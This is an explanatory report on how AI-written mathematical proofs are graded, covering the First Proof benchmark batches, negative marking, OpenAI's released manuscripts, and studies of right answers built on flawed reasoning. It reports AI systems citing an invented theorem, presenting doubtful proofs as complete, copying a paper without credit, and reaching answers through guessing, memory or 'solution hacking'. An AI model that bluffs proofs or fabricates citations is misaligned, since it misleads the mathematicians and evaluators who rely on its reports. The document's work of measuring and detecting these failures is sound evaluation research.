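A general-purpose grader also tends to overmark weak proofs. When o3 graded without a reference solution or marking scheme, it gave proofs that experts had marked from 0 to 2 an average of 1.7 points too many. ProofGrader did much better overall, but it sometimes rewarded solutions that copied the structure of a marking scheme or used advanced methods, even when their central claims were false. It undermarked about as often as it overmarked, for instance by deducting twice for one flaw or requiring a reason for every tiny step.

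Marks for presentation make the problem worse. A proof rubric from UMass Lowell (2021) rates fluency by how easy the writing makes the mathematics to check, and its top level requires clear organisation and defined quantities. These marks encourage a useful skill in students, but a language model can earn them very easily, even when its proof is wrong.

Small amounts of undeserved credit also add up. A model that gets 1 point on each of six olympiad problems totals 6, the same as a model that nearly solves one problem and fails the rest, although the second has done far more mathematics. Reporting the number of problems that scored 6 or 7, along with the total, would distinguish the two.

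The best protection is a marking scheme that lists the errors that earn no marks. An examiner who knows Maxwell's howler can specify that setting each factor equal to 4 earns nothing, however neat the working is. But the examiner has to anticipate the error, and model-written schemes tended to follow the official solution and omit other approaches. If the examiner doesn't know of a false method that gives the right roots, the grader has to spot the flaw without help from the scheme.

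## Crediting proofs that can be repaired

A mathematics journal referee who finds an error in a paper usually asks the author to correct it, and recommends rejection only if the error looks too serious to correct. A grader can likewise pass a model's proof despite a flaw, as long as a competent mathematician could fix the flaw without changing the proof's strategy. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, has graded AI systems on this principle and published the reasons for its verdicts.

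### Would the referee need to see the fix?

First Proof uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published, so a model can't look up the proofs. The organisers posted the first ten problems in February 2026, let anyone try them for a week and relied on an online discussion to settle which solutions were right. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, language models together solved at least six of the ten, but some solutions were nearly impossible to check. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes one of the organisers, Mohammed Abouzaid, explaining that some of the errors were ones no human who understood the terminology would make.

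The organisers therefore graded the second batch formally, and expert graders met at Harvard for two days to do so. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level problems that were absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), each of the ten problems had a human proof of at most eight pages, which another expert had checked. Several leading models had already failed to solve the problems in trials of up to 30 minutes.

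Four systems then had 24 hours to attempt all ten problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and check their output: ProofCouncil from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, the UCLA Moonshot Harness, and Momus from Princeton. The four systems produced 39 solutions rather than 40 because errors on OpenAI's servers left ProofCouncil with no output for problem 6.

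Thirty referees took part, three for each problem, and two or three of them read each solution. They didn't know which system had written it, because the organisers had replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger. The referees chose from four verdicts, and the editors then settled on one for each solution:

- **Essentially flawless:** any disagreements are about style.
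- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors that someone can readily correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but a flaw in carrying it out needs significant work.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two verdicts count as a pass. When referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones, the editors gave them a test for any proof with a mathematical error or gap. The referee was to imagine a mathematician who knew the field fixing the flaw. If the referee would be confident enough in the result to see "no need to review their correction", the flaw was minor and the proof passed. The editors also ruled that a correct and comprehensible proof must receive minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations.

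This rule gives no marks for half a proof, so it is stricter than examiners, who give partial credit. But it is more lenient than a proof assistant such as Lean, which rejects any proof with a gap.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

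Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Momus might have done better without a software fault, which its developers say corrupted at least four of its calls to the model.

### Flaws that the referees forgave

First Proof labels each solution by problem and system, with A for ProofCouncil, B for UCLA, C for ChatGPT and D for Momus. Solution 1A is ProofCouncil's answer to problem 1, which asks whether a certain kind of infinite structure exists. ProofCouncil proved that it does. Halfway through, the solution gives an overview of the remaining strategy that one referee called "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". The same referee still rated the solution essentially flawless, because no step of the proof relies on the overview. The other referee asked for minor revisions because some of the wording was hard to follow, and the editors agreed.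 The false overview did not invalidate the proof, just as the earlier false remark about powers of two did not invalidate the reduction of 16/64.

In 2C, the proof did rely on the flawed step. Problem 2 is about a version of the Möbius band, the one-sided loop made by twisting a strip of paper and joining its ends. The proof needed a smooth construction of the band, and ChatGPT cited a 1930 paper by Michael Sadowsky for it, but Sadowsky's construction is not smooth enough. Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver had published a suitable one in 1977. The step was unsupported as written, but anyone in the field could supply the right reference, so the solution passed with minor revisions.

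Most of the editors' summaries of the twelve "minor revisions" verdicts are about poor writing or missing references, so the rule probably let few proofs with real mathematical errors pass. It did let some poor scholarship pass. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 adapts a paper by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line and with the same labels, but never cites it. A journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper immediately for this. First Proof passed the solution because the mathematics was correct.

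### A probable answer without a proof

The verdicts on problem 3 show most clearly that referees can reject a proof without rejecting its conclusion. In that problem, some objects have weights that add up to 1, and each one is put in a bag with probability p, independently of the others. On average, the bag holds a weight of p. The problem is to find the values of p for which the bag holds a weight of at least p with probability at least p, whatever the individual weights are.

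Simple cases rule out many values. With two objects of weight 1/2 and p between 1/2 and 1, both objects must go into the bag, and the chance of that is p², which is less than p. With three objects of weight 1/3 and p between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two must go in:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.4 this is 0.352, which is too small, and the same happens for every other p between 1/3 and 1/2. The values 1/2 and 1 both work, which leaves only those from 0 to 1/3. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, say one might suspect that all of these work too, but they could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting the problem to a conjecture that is almost 40 years old and still only partly resolved. They think proving it for the whole range may be about as hard as proving that conjecture.

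Solutions 3B and 3C both tried to prove the whole range. Each reduced it to two lemmas and cited papers for them, but the referees could not find the lemmas in those papers. They constructed a counterexample to one of the lemmas in 3B. They did not refute the corresponding lemma in 3C, but pointed out that even a slightly weaker version would imply a form of another open conjecture. A specialist could not be expected to fill such a gap, so every referee recommended rejection.

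The referees rejected both solutions as unproved, not as false. The counterexample refutes a lemma in 3B but does not determine whether the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3.

Solution 3A, by ProofCouncil, proved less but passed. It ruled out the same values as above and proved the inequality when p is 1/k for any positive whole number k, and when p is 2/k for k of at least 6. The 2/k result appears to be new. The solution missed the connection that would have covered every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, but what it proved was correct, and all three referees asked only for minor revisions. In solution 3D, Momus also proved the 1/k case, using a known argument without credit, but then claimed that the inequality holds only for these values and 0. Milojević and Sudakov's result shows that this claim is false, and the referees rejected the solution.

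Passing 3A is hard to justify under a literal reading of the repair test. The problem asks for every value of p, and no specialist could be trusted to complete that answer unsupervised. The referees seem to have compared the solution with what the problem's authors could prove, which was also incomplete. This was fair to the system, but it gives a pass on problem 3 a different meaning from a pass on a problem with a complete solution.

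### An invented theorem and a false claim

Problem 4 asks for a proof of a statement in geometry. In 4C, ChatGPT quoted an essentially equivalent theorem and deduced the statement from it. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, who also wrote the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem.

The conclusion of 4C is true, since Guth has proved the statement in the problem. But the solution quotes an invented theorem from which the conclusion follows trivially, so it assumes what it was supposed to prove. A grader who checked only whether each line followed from the previous one would find little to object to. Repairing the solution would require proving the invented theorem, which amounts to solving the problem.

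Solution 1D failed for a different reason. Momus tried to prove that the structure in problem 1 does not exist. It does exist, so no repair could make the proof valid. A referee who had the human solution could reject 1D without finding the flawed step. Momus also tried to prove a false statement in problem 8.

First Proof gave 1D, 3B, 3C and 4C the same verdict, "reject". Someone who built a list of false mathematical claims from the verdicts alone would wrongly include the true statement in 4C and the probably true one in 3B and 3C. The editors explain the differences between these cases in their written summaries.

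### Making a wrong proof worse than none

Honest failures and bluffs also received the same verdict in the second batch. In 4A, ProofCouncil went beyond the existing literature on problem 4 and made very clear that it had not proved the main result. It was rejected alongside 4C. Presenting a doubtful proof as complete therefore could not lower a system's number of passes. OpenAI's prompt for ChatGPT may have encouraged this, since it included the instruction to "not return until a complete proof is achieved".

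For its third batch, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade five systems on ten new problems. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a solution counted as correct if it scored 0.5 or more, and a problem without a submission scored 0.

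Suppose a sound proof scores 1 and a hopeless one −1, and a system thinks its proof has a probability q of being sound. Its expected score for submitting is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

This exceeds the 0 for submitting nothing only if q is above 50%. If the proof is untidy and would score only 0.5 even if its main idea worked, the expected score is 1.5q − 1, and the system should submit only if q is above two-thirds. In the second batch, a wrong proof lost no points, so submitting was worthwhile if the proof had any chance of success.

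The last column of the table applies the simplified scores of 1 and −1 to the actual results. The real totals would be less extreme, because many solutions presumably scored in between.

| System | Submitted | Correct | Total if each solution scored 1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| MerLean | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| Siege | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Humanize | 10 | 0 | −10 |

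Siege, a set of instructions from Anthropic for its model Claude Opus 5.5, was the only system to decline any problems, and it declined half of them. It has fewer correct solutions than MerLean, a harness built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, but it would have a higher total score. But First Proof's press release leads with the number of correct solutions, and by that measure a wrong answer is still no worse than a blank. A developer who wants a good headline therefore has a reason to make its system submit an answer to every problem. Negative marks change this incentive only if people pay attention to the total score.

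They also depend on a system's ability to detect when its proof is doubtful. Humanize, which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3, submitted solutions to all ten problems, and every one contained major errors. Leaving all ten blank would have scored better. It is harder to judge whether Siege was right to decline some problems. At least one other system solved each of them, but Siege's own proofs might still have been wrong.

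The reviewers scored attribution and exposition separately from correctness, which dealt with cases like the uncredited use of Schwartz's paper. They found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition, even though nine of the ten were correct.

### Repairs after publication

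On 6 October 2026, two days before the reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model with results on 372 unsolved problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean.

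OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists mended proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation among the changes. So not all 14 had a broken proof.

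The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the total, and the withdrawn and revised manuscripts together are 2.4%. These figures include only problems found in the first few days, so they are a minimum. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal in research mathematics.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the policy is to correct errors where possible and withdraw papers that can't be repaired. This resembles First Proof's distinction, but with better evidence, because readers can check a published correction, while a First Proof referee only predicts that a correction would work. But the policy relies on somebody finding the errors. An association of professional mathematicians objected to the release partly because mathematicians had not asked for the work, and urged them to stop cooperating with OpenAI.

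Errors can also spread between manuscripts that depend on one another. OpenAI's 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions) relies on two other new results from the same release. A reader who finds a flaw in either result would have to work out whether the paper needs the flawed part.

Jiang and colleagues built a system, Ansatz, that records such dependencies. In one experiment on the ten second-batch problems, the AI workers approved their own intermediate results, and a fresh model then reviewed 206 of them and rejected 20. Most of the rejected results did not invalidate a final proof, and after checking which proofs were affected, the team withdrew only one of the seven problems that the workers had counted as solved. Other errors may remain, because the reviewer was also a model and did not see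 every intermediate result.

### Gaps that look routine

Graders usually forgive a sign error, as the British olympiad does. Yet OpenAI could not repair the sign error that led to its withdrawals. The size of an error on the page is a poor guide to how much work it will take to fix.

The same is true of bad citations. In each of the following solutions from the second batch, a citation did not support the claim, but the repairs would have been very different.

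| Solution | Problem with the citation | Repair needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2C | The result is in a different paper | Change the reference | Minor revisions |
| 8A | One source covers only a special case and the other is irrelevant | Prove a new general result | Reject |
| 5C | The source proves a weaker result | Find an argument for the central step | Reject |
| 4C | The theorem is in no paper | Solve the problem | Reject |

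The editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble finding the flaw in 5C. Problem 5 asks whether a randomly changing system has at most one invariant measure, a probability distribution that stays the same as the system evolves. ChatGPT cited a theorem as if it held for every starting state, when it holds only for almost every one. The exceptions have probability zero under the known invariant measure, so many arguments can ignore them. But a second invariant measure could sit entirely on the exceptions, and the proof had to rule out a second measure. One referee explained the error, and all three recommended rejection.

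The referees of 8A had the opposite difficulty. They thought the unsupported claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. They found some ideas but concluded that a proof would need substantial work, and they debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject. The repair test depends on a referee being confident that someone else could easily prove the missing step, and a referee can lack that confidence while being fairly sure the step is true.

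It also doesn't depend directly on how long the repair would take. One referee of 10A thought the approach was correct and that an expert could fix everything in between two days and a week. The verdict was still major revisions, because the argument was confusing and parts of it had no justification. A referee with more faith in the field's experts might have left the repairs to them.

First Proof has not published a measure of how often referees would agree on this question, and it did not have anyone make the minor repairs. One could check the threshold directly by having specialists write the corrections without supervision and sending them to new referees. If many of the corrections failed, the threshold would be too lenient.

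The way language models write makes the judgement harder. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI solutions often explained routine steps in detail and then passed over the hardest one, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". In 8C, ChatGPT wrote clearly and at length about the easy material but gave only a vague paragraph where the main argument should have been, so a grader could not infer from the careful passages that the main argument was there.

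The referees had help in finding the hard step. Each problem's authors had described in advance what was new in their proof and how difficult it was, and the referees could also compare against the human solution. A grader of a new theorem has neither aid, so the safest course is to work out where the difficulty lies before reading the proof and to allow no gaps there, even ones that look routine.

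## How often right answers rest on flawed reasoning

If right answers rarely rest on flawed reasoning, a grader who checks only the final answer will make few errors. Since 2024, several teams have measured how often solutions with right answers contain flawed reasoning, and their figures range from 3.5% to more than 90%. The teams tested different models on different problems and used different definitions of a flaw.

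### Types of flaw

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, which they had trained with rewards only for correct final answers. They collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from four benchmarks, up to olympiad level. Four PhD students checked the reasoning. The team sorted 131 cases of a correct answer with flawed reasoning into six types.

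| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0, when the solution turns out to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Getting a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, when the question asks for numerator plus denominator (29 either way) | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Checking that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concluding that it always is | 21 |
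| Miracle steps | Solving a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writing x = 73, which is correct | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest possible triangle happens to be | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Getting x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

The most common type of flaw, such as not stating that x isn't 0, is also one of the easiest to forgive because anyone can fix it by adding a line. By contrast, justifying the jump from −827 to 73 requires solving the problem.

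Two solutions to the same problem show how much the flaws vary. Each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find its starting point. Two rounds return any point to where it began, so the starting point is also (−7, −1). Qwen3-4B treated each of the three moves as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. It got the right answer because two and six are both even. Another version of the model, which the team had rewarded for sound reasoning, proved that two rounds cancel out and correctly deduced the answer. It then added an unnecessary check, but wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). The team classed both solutions as flawed, although the answer in the second didn't depend on the slip.

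### Remembered answers

A model might produce a miracle step because it saw the problem and its answer during training, so it can write down the remembered answer even when its derivation fails. To test this, Mang and colleagues made Qwen3-4B answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The list contained the correct answer 83% of the time when the model had used a miracle step, compared with 63% for the other types of flaw.

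Blind guessing can't explain figures this high. The AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so 64 different guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. Educated guessing is harder to rule out. For one problem, the model's list included the correct answer, 809, but also 807, 808 and 810, so the model could have partly memorized the answer or estimated its rough size. The comparison also covers only 21 miracle steps, so a gap of 20 percentage points amounts to about four cases.

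The team describes the link with memorization as a correlation. Problems written after the model's training would make a better test, because the model could still make educated guesses but could not have memorized the answers.

### Measurements from 2024 and 2025

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave the clearest early evidence that right answers rest on flawed reasoning more often as problems get harder. Experts with doctoral-level training checked 1,700 solutions with right answers from twelve Qwen and Llama models, marking the earliest of any errors in each. They found errors in 3.5% of solutions to the school word problems in GSM8K and 18.8% of those to the competition problems in MATH. On two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, they found errors in 32.2% and 51.8%.

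The team collected up to five expert opinions on each solution and kept it only if three experts agreed on the result. This removed about 30% of the solutions. The experts found it harder to agree on flawed solutions than on sound ones, so the true rates of flawed reasoning may be somewhat higher.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for right answers, on a new dataset called MathOlympiadEval, which includes 146 problems that ask for an answer. Mathematics graduate students with contest experience checked the reasoning, and three of them reviewed each verdict in turn. The models got 117 answers right, but only 58 of those had sound reasoning. On IMO problems, they got 13 of 31 answers right, none with sound reasoning. Sound reasoning was more common among right answers to preliminary problems from the Chinese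 olympiad (28 of 52) and problems from OpenMathReasoning, a dataset for training models (30 of 52). The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions that were flawed, but its results table gives that figure as the sound share, which matches the totals.

Some of these flaws are blatant. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model derived the expression 5(x − 3)/(x − 5), where x is a side length, and stated that it equals 3. The correct answer is 3, but the expression equals 3 only if the side length is 0.

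Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, reported the largest gap between correct answers and fully correct solutions. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 new olympiad-level test problems written by IMO medallists. A solver must find the best constant in an inequality or choose the correct relation from six options. A solution counted as fully correct only if it had the right answer and passed four model graders, which looked for conclusions drawn from special cases, logical gaps, improper rounding and faulty arithmetic. On average, the 29 models tested answered 43.0% of the problems correctly, but only 5.0% of their solutions were fully correct.

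One solution that failed had to find the smallest value of

(a/(b + c))² + b/(c + a) + (c/(a + b))²

It tried a = b = c, which gives 1, and then a = 0 with b = c = 1, which gives 2. It concluded that the minimum is 1. This is correct, but two trials can't prove it. A proof needs only two facts. Since t² is never less than t − 1/4, the expression is at least

a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) − 1/2

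Nesbitt's inequality, a standard result, says that the three fractions add up to at least 3/2, so the total is at least 1.

IneqMath's figures for individual models also depend on a limit of 10,000 tokens (chunks of text) per solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 7.0% of the answers right under that limit, but 43% of its solutions were fully correct in a separate test on 40 of the problems, presumably with a higher limit.

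Models with similar answer accuracy can differ greatly in how often their reasoning is valid. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 experts, all former IMO participants or finalists in their country's selection, judge the proofs behind right answers to contest problems from MathArena. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 gave right answers about equally often, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. The paper reports that 59.5% of o3's answers had a correct proof. If that figure covers all its answers, about a third of the right ones had a flawed proof. If it covers only the right ones, about two-fifths did.

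### Models from 2026

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,528 solutions by eleven newer models to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. A panel of three models checked the solutions for what the team calls solution hacking, in which a model gets the right answer by searching, guessing or recalling a formula instead of giving the derivation that the question is meant to test.

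The panel flagged 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's right answers, 21.0% of GPT-5.5's and 44.1% of those from GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model. The table compares these results with the earlier ones. A dash means the team selected solutions by their answers or gave only the flawed share.

| Task | Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound reasoning | Flawed share of right answers | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
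| GSM8K | 12 Qwen and Llama models, 2024 | – | – | 3.5% | Experts |
| MATH | Same | – | – | 18.8% | Experts |
| OlympiadBench | Same | – | – | 32.2% | Experts |
| Omni-MATH | Same | – | – | 51.8% | Experts |
| MathOlympiadEval | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, 2025 | 80.1% | 39.7% | 50% | Graduate students |
| IneqMath | Grok 3 mini, 2025 | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% | Models |
| IneqMath | o3, 2025 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% | Models |
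| MathArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | – | – | About 8% | Experts |
| MathArena | o3, 2025 | – | – | 33–41% | Experts |
| Four mathematics benchmarks | Two versions of Qwen3-4B, 2025 | – | – | 35% | PhD students |
| Competitions and Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-4.1, 2025 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 44% | Models |
| Same | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | 44.0% | 40.4% | 8% | Models |
| Same | Kimi K3, 2026 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 11% | Models |
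| Same | GPT-5.5, 2026 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 21% | Models |
| Same | Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 24% | Models |

### Why the figures differ

Flawed reasoning is much more common on harder problems. Of all solutions, right or wrong, Ren and colleagues flagged 2.2% on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. A model that can solve a problem properly is less likely to guess, so the rate on any fixed set of problems should fall as models improve. It did fall across successive versions of GPT and Gemini, though Claude Opus 4.8 took more shortcuts than Opus 4.7.

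Mang and colleagues also tested larger models on 32 problems that Qwen3-4B had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. GPT-5 got 29 right, and only 4 of those solutions were flawed. o4-mini got 25 right, and 12 were flawed. We can therefore infer little from the old figures about current models on the same problems, but they may be a fair guide to what happens near the limit of a model's ability.

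Some answers are also easier to guess than others. PHYBench, a physics benchmark, is among the hardest sets that Ren and colleagues used, but it had the lowest share of flagged solutions, at 16%, compared with 42% for the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The team suggests that models can search for a whole number more easily than for a formula, though it didn't test this directly. In IneqMath, a solver who always picked the most common relation would get 26% of the relation questions right. But models did worse on these questions than on those asking for a constant, so lucky guesses can't explain most of the gap there.

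Graders also differ over how many steps a solution may skip. The experts who graded the Open Proof Corpus received written guidance on which omissions to accept. IneqMath's grader for logical gaps was instructed to fail any solution that says an optimization method confirms a bound but doesn't show the main steps. It failed 85% of all solutions, counting those with right and wrong answers. An expert reader might have filled some of those gaps easily. A strict rule affects short solutions most. Mang and colleagues noted that o4-mini often wrote so little that the annotators struggled to assess its reasoning, which may have raised its rate of flawed reasoning.

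A lenient rule can go wrong too, because a gap that takes one line to fill may be the whole problem. One question in MathOlympiadEval gives f(0) = 1008 and two conditions that hold for every x:

f(x + 4) − f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)

f(x + 12) − f(x) ≥ 6(x + 5)

The problem is to find f(2016)/2016. The model assumed without justification that f was quadratic and got 504, which is correct. Applying the upper condition three times shows that f(x + 12) − f(x) is at most 6(x + 5). The lower condition makes it at least that, so both inequalities must be equalities. Every function that satisfies both conditions therefore gives 504, quadratic or not. The model left out this very short argument, which was the only thing the problem tested.

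Even when graders use a scale, the share of right answers counted as having flawed reasoning depends on the cutoff. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) automatically scored the reasoning behind 996 right answers, and 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less. That share includes only the worst reasoning, and it would be much higher if a passing score required every step.

Some teams also count harmless slips. Another MathOlympiadEval problem concerns four passwords, A to D. Each week a station picks one at random from the three it didn't use the week before. If it uses A in week 1, what is the chance that it uses A in week 7? The solution correctly reasoned that each week's chance is a third of the chance that A was not in use the week before:

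1, 0, 1/3, 2/9, 7/27, 20/81, 61/243

The model proved the answer, then checked it with a general formula that had a wrong sign, and made a second sign error that cancelled the first. Guo, Yang and colleagues classed the solution as flawed and said that it reached the right answer paradoxically, but the proof was complete before either error occurred.

Solution hacking is also a different measure, because it includes some sound arguments. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a question asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied runs of six primes until a product matched. The team calls this a hack because the model searched instead of using number theory. But a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so the multiplication proves that the answer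 is right. A tester measuring skill in number theory may reasonably withhold credit, but the answer isn't lucky. The rates for 2026 models therefore can't be read directly as rates of lucky answers.

### Errors by the judges

When people or models judge the reasoning, their mistakes enter the rate as well. Suppose a share f of right answers truly have flawed reasoning, and the judge passes a share a of the flawed solutions and fails a share r of the sound ones. The measured rate is then

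f × (1 − a) + (1 − f) × r

Mang and colleagues compared human verdicts with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 859 right answers from the two versions of Qwen3-4B. Taking the human verdicts as correct, Gemini passed 9 of 304 flawed solutions (3%) and failed 93 of 555 sound ones (17%). With those error rates, Gemini would fail 17% of a model's right answers even if the reasoning behind all of them were sound. If 10% of the right answers rested on flawed reasoning, the measured rate would be 25%, and if 50% did, it would be 57%.

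The same pattern appears in the results for each benchmark, which include the AMC, an American school contest easier than the AIME.

| Benchmark | Right answers | Flawed according to people | Flawed according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 44 (14%) | 94 (30%) |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 (41%) | 36 (51%) |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 (45%) | 122 (52%) |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 (53%) | 136 (58%) |

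On MATH, the model judge more than doubled the rate, while on OlympiadBench it added only 5 points. False rejections matter most when most of the reasoning is sound, as is increasingly true of strong models. Requiring several judges to pass a solution, as IneqMath does, can increase false rejections. If each of four judges independently failed 5% of sound solutions, together they would fail 19%.

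The published figures may not be lower bounds, although Ren and colleagues argue that they are because their panel missed more hacks than it raised false alarms. In a sample of solutions labelled by experts, the panel missed 39% of hacks and flagged 17% of clean solutions. But the team had deliberately stocked that sample with suspicious cases, and the experts found hacks in 35% of it. With the same error rates, the panel would overstate any true rate below about 30%. GPT-5.5's 21% would then correspond to a true rate of only about 9%. This correction is too crude to rely on, because it would make Kimi K3's rate negative. The panel must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of clean solutions in the main test than in the sample.

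Gemini 3.1 Pro's 8.2% is also not directly comparable with the rates for models outside the panel. Gemini was one of the three judges and could not judge its own work, so its solutions were flagged only when both other judges agreed. For models outside the panel, two votes out of three were enough.

Human judges make mistakes too. On the Open Proof Corpus, two judges of the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, and Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from this that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. If judges were as likely to reject a valid proof as to accept a flawed one, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8% would fall to about 3%, while o3's rate would hardly change. But most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so the true rates could also be higher than the measured ones.

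Wrong answer keys raise the share of answers marked right that rest on flawed reasoning. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including incorrect reference solutions. Grading against a wrong key excludes sound solutions from the count of right answers and includes solutions that match the key, which almost certainly contain errors.

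Even when a flaw is genuine, the model may have had a sound argument that it didn't write down. Ren and colleagues tested this by telling three models to give a rigorous derivation or say that they couldn't. On the hardest problems, the strictest instructions lowered the share of right answers from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of solutions that were right and free of shortcuts also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so the models had mostly used shortcuts because they had no better argument. On competition mathematics, one version of the instructions raised the share of properly derived answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could sometimes supply a sound argument when asked.

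The measured share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning differs enough between models to change rankings. GPT-5.5 got 48.1% of answers right, and Kimi K3 got 46.9%. With the flagged solutions removed, Kimi K3 led by 41.7% to 38.0%. Some of those solutions were probably sound, like the search for six primes, so the new order isn't certain either. But the original lead was only 1.2 points, and a small difference in luck could reverse it.

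## Whether graders notice the flaw

Marking the reasoning is worthwhile only if the grader can judge it separately from the answer. A grader who passes every argument that ends in the right number gets the same results as answer-only scoring, with more work. Failing sound arguments because they look unfamiliar is worse, since answer-only scoring would have passed them. Experiments from 2026 found both errors in model graders.

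### Planted flaws

Sun and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took sound solutions to school and competition problems, mostly from GSM8K and MATH, and introduced one of four kinds of flaw into the reasoning while keeping the final answer.

| Planted flaw | How the team made it | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Deleted a fact from the question that the solution uses | 258 |
| Shuffled steps | Put the lines of the solution in random order | 259 |
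| Missing step | Deleted an essential line | 228 |
| Circular argument | Had a model write confident prose that merely asserts the answer | 256 |

There were also two control sets of 861 solutions each, one with sound reasoning and right answers and the other with flawed reasoning and wrong answers. Graders marked every solution from 0 to 3, and a mark below 3 counted as noticing a flaw.

Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself. On the control sets, each gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and caught at least 97.4% of the flawed ones with wrong answers. The models caught far fewer of the flawed solutions with right answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, caught 25.2% of these, and GPT-5, from 2025, caught 51.6%. Among the 2026 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 78.9% and Claude Fable 5, the best, caught 83.4%.

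A pass from some of these graders is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. Suppose 80% of a model's correct answers rest on sound reasoning, and a grader passes 95% of sound solutions, as all nine roughly do. A pass from o1 then raises the chance that the reasoning is sound from 80% to 84%. A pass from GPT-5 raises it to 89%, and one from Claude Fable 5 raises it to 96%.

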